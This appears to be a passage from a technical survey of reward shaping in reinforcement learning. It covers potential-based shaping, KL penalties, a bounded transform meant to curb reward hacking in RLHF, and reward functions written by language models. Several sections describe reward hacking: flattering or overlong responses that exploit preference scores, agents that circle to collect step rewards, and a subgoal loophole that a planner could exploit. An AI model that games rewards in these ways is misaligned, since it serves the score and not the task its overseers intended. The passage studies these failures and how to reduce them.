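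*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses potential-based shaping only as a model of what good step rewards should look like. The paper offers no guarantee of optimality and notes that the true value function is unknown. A guarantee would require only that the rewards take the exact potential-based form, even if the true values are unknown.

### When there is no task reward to preserve

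When answers are checked, the trainer has a task reward R and adds guidance to it. A preference score instead replaces a task reward that nobody can write down. Bahrpeyma's classification of methods separates these cases as additive shaping and reward replacement. Adding potential-based shaping to a preference score would protect only that score, including any bias towards long and flattering responses. Rahman and colleagues also replaced the task reward, since their verdicts came from a model and not from known answers.

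Trainers usually add a *KL penalty* to the preference score. It lowers the reward when the model gives words different probabilities from those it gave before this stage of training. The penalty is not potential-based. Trainers intend it to change which behaviour is optimal, because they assume the score is least reliable for responses unlike those the model used to write.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the term "reward shaping" for something else again. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They add nothing to the score r but pass it through a function that levels off:

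reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − r_ref))

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. The result is the probability, according to the preference model, that a person would prefer the new response to the reference. A response that scores the same as the reference earns 0.5, one that scores 2 higher earns 0.88, and one that scores 8 higher earns 0.9997.

For any single prompt, the transformation keeps responses in the same order, so without a KL penalty the best policy is unchanged, including its flaws. But the transformation can change which of two policies has the higher average reward. Suppose one policy always scores 2 above the reference, while another matches the reference half the time and scores 8 above it otherwise. The second has the higher average margin before the transformation, 4 against 2, but the first has the higher average reward afterwards, 0.88 against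 0.75. Potential-based shaping would have preserved both the order of responses and the order of policies. Capping the reward also makes the KL penalty more effective, because a model that starts at 0.5 can gain at most another 0.5 by drifting away from its earlier behaviour.

Fu and colleagues used PPO to train Gemma2-2B, a small language model, and compared its responses with those it gave before reinforcement learning. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged which response was better. After adjustment for length, the model trained on the raw score won 0.1% of comparisons, while the one trained on the transformed score won 70.8%.

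Clipping the score to within one standard deviation of its running average bounded it but still led to a win rate of 0.0%, perhaps because the average, and so the ceiling, can rise as the model learns to exploit the score. Rescaling the score by its running minimum and maximum gave a win rate of 67.0%, nearly as high as the new method's. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to easier training of the critic, which predicts very large rewards poorly. Consistent with this, the transformation helped less with an algorithm that has no critic.

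### Reward functions written by a language model

Language models can also write rewards for other agents. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a Python reward function from a task description, then used it to train PPO agents. The tasks included small grid worlds with keys, doors and lava.

The most damaging kind of failure, called *reward flooding*, occurs when small rewards at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. One function gave 0.02 for each move forward, so fifty moves earned as much as the task reward of 1. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. Other functions were wrong about the environment, for example by confusing the codes for different actions. A few gave bonuses too small to help.

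Wang and colleagues then added a repair loop. They briefly train an agent on the new reward. If its average shaped reward is above 0.5 but it succeeds less than 20% of the time, a program warns the language model that the agent may be collecting guidance rewards without doing the task. The language model can revise its reward function up to three times. This loop automates the check that Knox recommends to human designers. The table shows success rates over ten runs.

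| Task | No guidance | Written once | After repair | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The standard deviation was 47 points, so the 58.3% average combines runs that mostly succeeded with runs that mostly failed. In the last two tasks, agents did best with no guidance.

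It is less clear that diagnosing the fault repaired the rewards. The repair instructions also included a general list of common mistakes, which the first attempt did not have. When Wang and colleagues kept the list but removed the specific diagnosis, success was 87.6% on DoorKey and 70.7% on KeyCorridor, not reliably different from the full method. Without either, success fell to 68.6% and 11.5%. They then gave the first attempt the same list and a complete description of the environment, and tested three language models on both tasks. None of the six differences between first attempt and repair was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Much of the benefit may therefore come from better instructions at the start.

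The warning about collected guidance can also lower success. In a smaller test with three runs, removing the warning raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, which suggests that it had led the language model to rewrite rewards that were working.

Wang and colleagues state that their rewards are not potential-based and carry no guarantee. They used PPO throughout, so a reward repaired this way could be overfit to PPO, as could one that a person tuned by trial and error.

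### Asking for a potential instead

If the language model supplies a potential, its mistakes cannot change which policy is best. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, a language model breaks a task into subgoals and scores the agent's progress towards the current subgoal from 0 to 1. This score, multiplied by a constant, is the potential Φ(s, g) for state s and subgoal g.

The paper offers a proof of policy invariance, but its shaping term, γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), uses the same subgoal in both halves, so consecutive terms no longer cancel when the subgoal changes. Suppose the agent picks up a key and scores 1 for "get the key", and its score for the next subgoal, "open the door", starts at 0.2. The next shaping term subtracts 0.2 instead of 1, so without discounting the agent keeps 0.8. An agent that could make the planner set the same subgoal again might collect this repeatedly.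 Using the new subgoal in the first half of the term, γΦ(s′, g′), would restore the cancellation.

The paper checks the result on a process with three states, using four different potentials, and the best policy is the same each time. The check includes no change of subgoal, so it could not reveal the problem. It also leaves a potential on the final state. With a constant potential of 1, the start has a shaped value of 0.71, but this would be −0.1 if the final state's potential were zero. This did not change the best policy for any of the four potentials, but a potential of −10 on the final state and 0 elsewhere would make it better never to finish.

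The practical tests are limited. On 20 grid tasks, the plans covered 54.8% of the subgoals that people had listed, and each plan contained about five subgoals that matched none of those listed. The paper does not compare the full system with other methods on a benchmark.

Müller and Kudenko (2026) test the idea more fully in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. A small model that can interpret images is given two pictures of a simulated robot and a description of its goal, and picks the picture that shows more progress. The researchers train a network to predict these choices, map its output to the range from 0 to 0.9, and use the result as the potential, which they set to zero in final states. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, so the step that reaches it always has a shaped reward of at least 0.1, and the agent has an immediate reason to finish.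 Whenever the network changes, they recompute the shaping rewards in stored experience.

An earlier method, RL-VLM-F, used choices like these to train the reward itself, so an agent could permanently exploit a wrong choice. Müller and Kudenko report that on robot tasks in the Meta-World and Franka Kitchen simulators, their agents learned from less experience even though the small model's choices were often unreliable. They argue that bad choices can only reduce the speed-up, not worsen the learned policy. That is true of the optimal policy, but the MiniGrid experiments showed that it is not always true of an agent with limited training.
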